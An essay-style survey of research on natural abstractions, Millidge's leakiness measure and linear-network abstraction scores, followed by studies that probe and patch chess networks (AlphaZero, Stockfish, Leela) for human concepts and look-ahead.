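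Two flips of a coin with unknown bias show how a small approximation error can mislead. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, a head on the first flip raises the probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. Neither flip reveals the bias, however, and the 2023 post *Natural Latents* gives this as a case where no good natural latent exists. Yet a constant, which carries no information, satisfies redundancy perfectly and misses mediation by only 0.08 bits. The error is small because the flips share only 0.08 bits of information, none of which the constant captures. An error in bits is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the amount of information the variables share.

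The 2023 post began with a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about R, not that they determine it. The theorem fails under this condition. For a counterexample, let B be a bit that appears only in X₁, let U be the result of a separate fair coin flip, and let R be 1 if B and U differ and 0 if they match. U is equally likely to match B or differ from it, so neither X₁ nor X₂ gives any information about R, and the condition holds. Now let M include U. Someone who knows M and then learns R can work out B, so R gives information about the data that M does not.

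The 2023 post excludes such cases with a third condition, and the 2025 paper avoids them by requiring each part to determine R. Under the paper's stricter definition, the coin's bias qualifies only after rounding, because no finite number of flips determines an exact real number. With fine rounding, the batches still give different last digits, while coarse rounding discards information that they share.

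Some concepts fit the redundancy condition badly at any level of precision. One reader of the theory asked where the number three is in a room with a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor. The number can't be recovered from any one object alone. It might be recoverable if the data were divided differently, perhaps by comparing many groups of three things, but then the result would depend largely on the choice of division.

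Check in chess has the same problem. If someone cuts the board down the middle, it may be impossible to tell from either half alone that a rook on the left is attacking a king on the right. The two parts could instead be the current position and the moves that follow, since a player in check has to respond to it. But different situations can lead to the same moves, so one could infer the check from the moves only some of the time.

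### What a decision-maker has to remember

Even where a natural latent exists, a learner needs a reason to store it, and Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem offers one. The theorem revises the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. It concerns a system that must record information now for decisions it will make later.

The system sees data X about an unknown state S. It writes a memory M based on X and then loses access to X. Later it learns which problem Y it faces and chooses an action using only M and Y. If the possible problems are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best choice every time is equivalent to the probability distribution P(S | X), which gives the probability of each possible state given the data.

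For example, a weather forecaster might use today's instrument readings (X) to predict whether it will rain tomorrow (S). The problem Y is a customer's threshold, such as a farmer's plan to cover the hay if the chance of rain exceeds 42 percent. Two sets of readings that imply the same chance of rain always call for the same advice, so the forecaster can forget the difference between them. Two sets that imply 40 and 45 percent call for different advice to this farmer. If customers could have any threshold, the forecaster needs to remember only the exact chance of rain.

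Suppose instead that every customer has a threshold of 30 percent. One bit is then enough to record whether the chance is above or below 30 percent. What an efficient system keeps therefore depends on the range of decisions it faces. This gives some mathematical support to the earlier claim that systems with different goals will converge only if they have general ability. Systems that face a wide range of problems have to keep nearly everything their data imply about the state, while narrow ones, such as a single chess heuristic, can keep much less, and what they keep can differ.

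The theorem describes an ideal system that makes the best possible decisions from the smallest possible memory, and a trained network may do neither. "Equivalent to P(S | X)" describes what information the memory contains. It doesn't imply that the memory divides into recognisable concepts or is small in absolute terms. If S is the state of a whole city, the distribution could be enormous.

### Abstractions as answers to questions

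In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries of a system that someone can use to answer a particular set of queries about it, so whether something is an abstraction depends on its purpose. Programmers say that an abstraction "leaks" when a hidden detail affects the result anyway, and Millidge quantifies this leakage.

Let p(x) be the true distribution of the system's states and a the summary. Someone who has only the summary must guess the rest. Millidge has them choose the distribution m(a) that is as uncertain as possible while still agreeing with a, a rule known as the principle of maximum entropy. For a query Q, the leakiness is

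L(Q) = D[Q(p(x)) ‖ Q(m(a))],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For several queries, Millidge averages the leakiness, weighting each query by how likely it is. An abstraction is perfect for a set of queries if the average is zero.

Suppose a trick die shows 1 half the time and 6 the other half, and a summary gives only the average roll, 3.5. Someone with only the summary assumes a fair die, because that is the most uncertain distribution with that average. They correctly give a 50 percent chance that the next roll will be even, and the same chance that it will be more than three, so the leakiness is zero for both questions. But they give a one-third chance of rolling a 1 or a 6, which is actually certain, so the leakiness for that question is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the three questions are equally likely,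 the average leakiness is about 0.5 bits. How well a summary works therefore depends on which questions someone asks.

Any abstraction is perfect if the only queries are trivial, such as one whose answer is always yes. The hardest query is to reproduce the system's full distribution. A summary is enough to do this only if the true distribution is the most uncertain one consistent with the summary.

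Millidge still expects some abstractions to serve many purposes. His main example is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell curve whatever the individual quantities look like, provided their variance is finite. The mean and variance then describe the total very well. Processes of this kind preserve a few facts and lose the rest, so the answers to many different questions depend on the same few facts. Millidge presents this part of his argument as intuitive and speculative. The natural latent theorems make it more precise for one family of questions, those about what can be learned about one part of the world from another.

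### Who chooses the parts

All of these results rest on something chosen in advance. Millidge takes the queries as given, and Wentworth and Lorell take the division of the data into parts as given. Critics who reviewed the research programme in 2023 argued that this choice could determine which abstractions count as natural.

Whether a variable is a natural latent can depend on how the same data are divided into parts. Suppose the data consist of four readings, two from thermometers that always agree and two from unrelated sources of static. If each part contains one thermometer reading and one static reading, the temperature is an exact natural latent. If one part contains both thermometer readings and the other contains both static readings, the parts are independent, so the temperature is no longer a natural latent.

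Wentworth answers that physics determines the division into parts. Influences travel through space from one place to its neighbours, so the sensible parts are patches of space and time, and nobody has reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches. How someone describes each patch internally doesn't matter, because recoding a part's contents doesn't affect either condition. One critic was not convinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. That description is reasonable but combines information from across the whole group.

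I think the reply works better for a gas than for a chess game or a conversation, where it is much less obvious what the patches are.

A similar worry is that which abstractions are natural may depend on a person's goals. Wentworth replies that pressure is natural even for someone who cares only about the exact position of one molecule, if they want to predict its later position from the current state of the gas, because chaos means that little else about that state helps with the prediction. This reply doesn't apply to systems without chaos. On the 6 × 6 pixel board described earlier, a black pixel stays black until a player flips it, so every detail of the board remains useful for predicting its future, and the choice between "top half" and "rim" depends on what the player is scored on.

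Philosophers of physics raise a further objection that applies even to the gas. Deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules requires a decision about which microscopic states to group together, and an extra assumption, the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. On this view, temperature can't simply be read off the motion of the molecules. The theorems answer only part of this objection. If two learners make the same predictions and divide the data the same way, they have no further choice about what the natural latent is, but the theorems don't explain why they should divide the data the same way.

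### From variables to networks

A natural latent can also be very large, so a variable that every learner shares may still take billions of bits to write down. Suppose two hard drives hold identical copies of the same files. Either drive determines the full contents, and once the contents are known, neither drive gives any further information about the other. The natural latent is therefore every file on the drive. Wentworth had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that shared, deterministic facts of this kind are low-dimensional in practice, but he conceded to the 2023 critics that this is arguably false in general.

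The critics also complained that the results available at the time mostly concerned infinitely large systems, that they did not cover how a learner encodes an abstraction, and that nobody had run a major experiment two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth agreed with the first two complaints. The later work on natural latents largely resolves the first, because its error bounds apply to finite data.

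These results don't limit how a latent encodes information. "M determines R" means only that some function takes M to R, and that function may be very complicated. For example, if Bob's latent stored the temperature in encrypted form along with the key, the temperature would still be a function of the latent, but a simple probe would probably miss it. Wentworth said that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He also thought that while the details of the theory were unsettled, it was hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

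The theorems do not show that training will find natural latents either. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often should. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel benefits from a mediator that contains nothing superfluous, and one with unreliable inputs benefits from a variable it can recover from any of them. Another reviewer of the programme asked for firmer results on how many examples and how much computation a learner would need to acquire these abstractions. The theorems are also about variables, and they place no limit on the length of a computation that uses those variables, such as a chess heuristic.

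### An exact solution for training

Theorists can sometimes follow training exactly if the network is simple enough. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) do this in *How are linear representations learned?* for linear networks, whose units only compute weighted sums. They use "abstraction" in a sense borrowed from neuroscience, which differs from Wentworth's. In this sense, a network represents a concept abstractly if the concept corresponds to the same direction in its activations in every context.

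The model has two concepts, shape and colour, and four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. One arrow runs from the average activation for red circles to the average for red squares, and another runs from the average for blue circles to the average for blue squares. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If α is close to 1, a probe trained to recognise squares using only red objects will tend to work on blue ones too.

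What lowers the score is any tendency to treat particular combinations as special, for example by grouping red squares with blue circles. Let ν be the strength of this interaction divided by the strength of the plain difference between squares and circles. Then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs have their own value, ν_x, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network is learning to produce, with ν_y. Yang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer ends training at

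α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

For instance, if ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, the raw inputs have a score of 0.60 and the targets have a score of 0.92. The trained network ends up in between, at 0.82. Its starting weights don't affect this final score, as long as they contain some trace of both the shape signal and the interaction.

This bears on the dispute about whether abstractions come from the world or from the learner's goals. In the formula, the inputs represent the world and the targets represent the task, and the two enter symmetrically. Either perfectly clean inputs or perfectly clean targets are enough for a perfect score.

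The inputs and targets have equal weight only when the network has one hidden layer. With L hidden layers, the targets have L times as much weight as the inputs on a suitably transformed scale. In the same example, a network with six hidden layers would finish at 0.90, closer to the targets' 0.92. The abstractions in deep linear networks of this kind therefore come mostly from the task.

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function after each weighted sum, and the results depend on which function is used. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. For very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Yang and colleagues find that the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in the linear case. Clean targets no longer guarantee a perfect score. Under some further symmetry assumptions, they give one only if ν_x is at most 1, and as ν_x grows without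 limit, the score falls towards −1, the value at which the two arrows point in opposite directions.

When the task and data favour shape over the interaction, a linear network that starts with a low abstraction score rises above its final score before falling back. Smaller initial weights bring the score closer to perfect and keep it there longer. If the weights start small enough, the network could look perfectly abstract at any realistic stopping point, even though its score would eventually fall. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore differ only because one trained for longer.

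To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assume that the output layer is always optimal for the current activations and that the data are highly symmetrical with respect to the concepts. They also choose the two concepts, so the model shows how a network comes to represent shape consistently, but not whether it would have picked out shape on its own. Two networks with the same score might still represent shape along quite different directions.

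Some of the predictions hold outside the model. In small image-recognition networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes, larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached during training, and deeper networks finished with higher scores. The theory also predicts that the nonlinear functions it covers never strengthen a positive alignment and usually weaken it. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the nonlinear function from one block just before the activations they measured. They used 18 concepts that relate words in two languages, such as the English and Spanish words for "man". Alignment rose for all 18, and probes generalised at least as well as before for 17, but the average accuracy gain was only about one percentage point.

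## Probing chess networks for human concepts

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have copied any concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for 209 human concepts in the network and could read many of them from its activations, though seldom perfectly.

Chess networks also bear on Ruthenis's claim that heuristics compress well. If a few human concepts predict how a network evaluates a position, they give a short summary of its evaluation behaviour. The available figures suggest that such concepts predict much of the evaluation but leave a substantial part unexplained.

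### How the AlphaZero study worked

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The search procedure calls the network repeatedly to explore possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for every square of the board.

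The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "White has both bishops" equals 1 or 0, while mobility is a score that depends on how many squares the pieces attack. They took 93 concepts from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the program, and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and pawn formations. After calculating these concepts for positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on positions held back from training.

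Each probe was little more than a weighted sum of activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The probes had to be simple because the board position determines all of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could work out whether White is in check from the raw board alone. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds on the network's activations and fails on the raw board, the network must have done most of the computation. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. They also checked that the probes could not predict random numbers.

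For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probes by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

For numerical concepts, a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that coin-flipping scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

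### When and where the concepts appear

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. The probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other features, began to improve a little earlier and levelled off around step 128,000. From step 64,000 onwards, its r² after ten layers was above 0.75.

Probe accuracy usually rose with depth until about the tenth layer and then stayed level or fell. Part of the rise occurs because each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so tracing a bishop's path across the board takes several layers. A probe for "can capture the opponent's queen" improves gradually through the early layers because short captures become readable before long ones. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one move kept improving throughout the network.

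In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats, material and imbalance (a score for combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Probing only the last layer would therefore have missed this information. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use it and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

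Some concepts were hard to find in any layer. Chess players often count how many of their pawns stand on the same colour of square as their bishop, since those pawns can block it. The probes predicted this number badly even at the best layer, and for a few other concepts they did no better than guessing the average. Many of the failures involved pawns. The board usually has more pawns than any other piece, so a probe may need many weights to track them, which the penalty discourages. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

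McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05 percent of test positions where the tenth-layer probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did. White could capture the black queen in all 12, often partway through an exchange of queens.

They attribute this to a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network does need to account for the coming capture. In these positions, the network's activations probably reflect the state of the game more accurately than the score the probe was trained to predict. An r² below 1 may therefore reflect a flaw in the handwritten definition of the concept as well as a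 gap in the network.

### From concepts to an evaluation

To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation v from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

Here each c is the value of a concept, each w is that concept's weight, b is a constant, and tanh is a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

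The first regression used only the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to these values, which nobody had given it.

They then fitted the formula to six broader features from Stockfish. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) repeated this across three training runs in the paper's journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Material and space had weights distinguishable from zero by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed after step 8,000 but became important only from about step 32,000, when the probes for many of these concepts also improved. Imbalance had little importance at any stage.

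Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the coauthors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, and that the version from step 32,000 had largely fixed this. He saw king safety as the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000. This order roughly matches the one in the fitted weights, which makes it less likely that the concepts can be read from the network but don't affect its play. But this is one expert's impression, and Kramnik also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect.

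The networks varied more in their choice of moves than in their concepts. A second training run produced much the same pattern of probe accuracy by layer and training step. But in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, two of four fully trained networks gave about 90 percent of their probability to one reply, the Berlin defence, while the other two gave 86 and 89 percent to a pawn move. Experts today regard the two replies as about equally good. A list of chess concepts and their weights probably wouldn't predict which one a given network prefers. Recording the choice takes only about one bit, but McGrath and colleagues report many such cases, and an exact summary of a network's play would have to include all of them.

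The fitted weights show only how much each feature counts relative to the others. For a behavioural summary, it matters more how much of the evaluation the features explain together, and a study of Stockfish's own network comes closer to measuring this.

### Why Stockfish moved to a neural network

Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation function for most of its history. Version 12 adopted a small neural network, and the program's strength rose by 80 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. A player with an 80-point advantage has an expected score of about 61 percent against the weaker player. Stockfish improved even though the network is slower to run, which slightly reduces how many positions the program can search.

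Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluations in version 14.1, which could still use either. They ran both on 100,000 positions without search, then fitted a weighted sum of the 13 handwritten features to the network's output.

Pálsson and Björnsson write that the features explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, but their breakdown by feature suggests a higher figure. They measured each feature's contribution by adding it to many combinations of the others and averaging the increase in r². These averages, called Shapley values, should add up to the r² of all the features together.

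| Feature | Contribution to r², neural network | Contribution to r², handwritten function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven others combined | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

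The handwritten function is a sum of these features, so its total is 1, as expected. The network's total is about 0.75, which would leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained by the human features. Pálsson and Björnsson also state that the features explain less than half of the variance, and they do not reconcile the two figures.

The remainder is hard to interpret, and king safety is an example. The handwritten measure of king safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to Stockfish's old one, but this may not mean that the network neglects the king. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network was generally better at judging threats, including forks, mating attacks and pawns that could promote. The handwritten function often overrated the danger from a rook or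 queen that could immediately attack the king.

The network seems to judge king safety in its own way, and better than the handwritten formula does. The formula is only a programmer's approximation of what strong human players mean by king safety, so the network may be closer to their concept even when it disagrees with the formula.

The gain of 80 points is good evidence that the old sum of features missed something that matters for winning. It is weaker evidence that the missing part consists of unfamiliar concepts, because a network can also do better by combining familiar ones more flexibly. Stockfish's network, for instance, sends each position through one of eight small sub-networks depending on how many pieces remain, so the same feature can count differently at each stage of the game.

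### What the remainder costs

Explaining three quarters of the variance sounds like most of the job, but it shortens an exact description surprisingly little. Suppose a network's evaluations follow a bell curve, and someone wants to record each one in steps of 1/32 of a standard deviation. This takes about 7 bits per position. If a summary has an r² of 0.75 and its errors also follow a bell curve, they are half as widely spread as the evaluations. Recording an error instead of the evaluation then saves 1 bit. In general, the saving is

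½ log₂ [1 / (1 − r²)]

bits per position. An r² of 0.5 saves only half a bit, and even an r² of 0.99 saves only 3.3.

On these assumptions, corrections would still have to supply at least 6 of the 7 bits after the Stockfish features are used. Defining the features also takes some code, which makes the summary longer. The 13 weights would work well for a reader who wanted only a rough idea of who is winning, because that reader could ignore most of the corrections.

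The remainder measures what this particular formula misses, so a better short formula may exist. The 12 positions with a capturable queen are an example. A short rule such as "check whether the queen is about to be taken" would probably remove many of the largest errors in that comparison. Other simple rules may exist that chess programmers never wrote down. The remainder could also consist of thousands of small exceptions with no pattern, in which case Ruthenis's claim would fail for the evaluation as a whole. A regression on human features can't tell these possibilities apart.

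### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

A direct way to investigate the remainder is to look for concepts in the network that people don't already use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this by using AlphaZero's own search. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

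v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. Such a direction tracks something that AlphaZero's preferred play increases. Among the directions that met the condition, they chose one with weights as small and sparse as possible.

Schut and colleagues discarded most of the resulting directions in two stages. First, they kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play according to it. They trained the earlier version on example positions and checked whether it then chose the right moves in new ones. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because those were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates remained.

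To support the idea that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack, Schut and colleagues fed the network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857, a difference of about 5 percent. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games were, if anything, slightly less varied by the same measure.

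This evidence is fairly indirect. Counting directions doesn't show how much the two sets overlap, and it gives a direction that matters in one unusual position the same weight as one that matters in every game. Both counts also describe AlphaZero's network, so if human games never activate a direction, that shows that human play seldom needs it, not that people lack the idea.

In the teaching experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

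| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves rather than learning a particular concept. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment had none. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

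One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes a pawn advance, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker, which lets White give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

Human players already use and have names for every idea in this example, including provoking weaknesses, improving pieces and sacrificing queens. The combination surprised the grandmaster, and Schut and colleagues say the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles. They suspect that people have stronger prior beliefs than the network about which ideas apply in which positions.

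I think this fits the weaker version of the hypothesis better than the strong one. AlphaZero and human players seem to share basic concepts but combine them differently. This is only limited evidence against human-compatibility, though, because the grandmasters apparently learned some of these combinations from about four worked examples per concept. A concept that people can learn that quickly is not very alien, even if nobody had used it before.

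### Deeper layers and shuffled pieces

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported a more pessimistic result for a different kind of network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers.

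In the early layers, the better probes were correct on about 70 to 85 percent of ordinary chess positions. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The drop is real, but it may only mean that the last layers, which have to produce a move, no longer need an explicit record of who controls the centre once earlier layers have used it. McGrath and colleagues considered the same explanation when some concepts faded in AlphaZero. The high scores in layer 2 also call for caution, because that layer is close to the raw board and a probe might do well there before the network has computed much.

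Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row at the start. The rules of movement and the strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. Expert players labelled the 240 test positions, 40 for each concept.

Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions for all six concepts. Lomasov and colleagues put the drop at 10 to 20 percent and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their results show a smaller drop, averaging 7.6 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 across the six concepts and three types of probe. It was largest for knight outposts and central pawn play, and smallest for control of the centre.

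The drop could come from the network or from the probe. A probe trained on ordinary positions may learn to rely on features that usually accompany a knight outpost there. It would then fail on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts the same way. Training a probe on Chess960 alone might have distinguished the two explanations, but its accuracy was also mostly lower than on ordinary chess, as expected with only 240 training positions. The experiment still shows that concept directions found in ordinary chess transfer imperfectly. If the network had one clean, general representation of an outpost and the probe had found it, shuffling the starting position should have made little difference to the probe's accuracy.

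### What a probe cannot show

A network may not use the information a probe reads. AlphaZero's layers pass much of their content forward unchanged, so a concept can stay readable even if later layers don't use it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on new positions, which rules out correlations specific to the training sample but not those that also hold in the new positions.

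Probes can also detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. To find others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which does a similar job to a sparse autoencoder. They extracted 36 recurring patterns from each layer's activations, 720 in all, and examined where on the board each one was active.

Some patterns had a clear meaning. One in the first layer marked squares within three steps along a diagonal, an early stage in working out how bishops and queens can move. Another, in the third layer, appeared to count the enemy pieces that could reach each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained, and probe accuracy levelled off around the tenth layer. This suggests that the 209 human concepts mostly describe what happens in the first half of the network. The second half may contain concepts nobody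 has named, or it may mostly be choosing a move.

Experimenters can seldom change one concept in a chess position without changing others, which makes it hard to test whether a network uses that concept. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from attack and the opponent can capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety would also expose the king to check, and would probably change several other concepts. Activation patching avoids this problem by changing the network's activations instead of the board, although it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

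## Intervening on chess networks to see what they use

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. A bot that uses the network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) used activation patching to test whether the network works out future moves or only recognises patterns on the current board. The paper found that in difficult positions, the network's choice of move depends on information about a move two turns away, and that much of this information is stored in the activations for a single square.

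The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Information passes between squares through 24 attention heads in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention entry, a number that sets how much information flows from one square to the other. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries for any position. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations on the piece's starting square and target square.

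### Choosing the positions

Players can handle many positions without thinking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where look-ahead would help. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's second.

The researchers removed easy puzzles using a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the player's correct moves. The full network, with 109 million weights, had to give each of those moves at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply, which made the third move predictable in principle. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

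Patching also requires a second board to take activations from. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. The researchers wanted a change that spoiled the best move for a subtle reason, so it had to push the full network's probability for that move below 10 percent while barely affecting the weak network.

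This filtering makes the effects easier to find but limits the conclusions to hard tactical positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Most of the effects are weaker when the reply lands on a different square.

### A knight sacrifice, square by square

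In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered board differs from the original at h6, which is on the file where the rook gives mate.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They repeated this for every square and layer. In an early layer, h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the boards differ there. In a middle layer it was h4, where the rook will land two turns later, and in a late layer it was g6, where the knight is about to land.

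The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect by the drop in the correct move's log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is that move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the target squares of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

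The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### Heads that link present and future moves

Information stored at h4 can influence the choice of a move to g6 only if the network moves it to g6. Patching the attention head L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, that head's largest attention entry was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

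Setting that one entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries the network computes for each position, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. That is enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, the effect of the single entry was smaller than 1.5, so it is probably one of several routes.

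Other heads link squares according to how the pieces move. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after the third move. To test this, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from the square where it lands. In the knight sacrifice, this would mean blocking what the rook heads carry from h4 to any square except d4. The exception would let the network still represent the rook's move, but not its consequences.

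The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested this way. All the tested puzzles continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, made little difference.

The designers supplied some of this geometry by including in each square's input a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The network still had to learn which of those squares matter for which piece, and to apply this to pieces that have not moved yet.

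### Reading the third move

The entry in L12H12 also suggested how to build a probe. Given the first move's target square, the probe gives every square y on the board a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y stands for the activations on square y, h₁ for those on the first move's target square, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. A second step of the same kind predicts where the piece starts.

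Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it predicted the correct target square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on an untrained network, so most of the probe's accuracy comes from what the network learned in training.

The 92 percent figure applies to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clear best line. In an ordinary position with several reasonable continuations, there may be no single third move to predict. Like the AlphaZero probes, this probe can't show that the network uses the information, but the patching results do.

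### A few squares, but how much of the board?

The effects are concentrated on a few squares, which suggests that a chess network's choice of first move depends more on some squares than others. If it depended equally on the whole board, patching one of the 64 squares would rarely have such a large effect.

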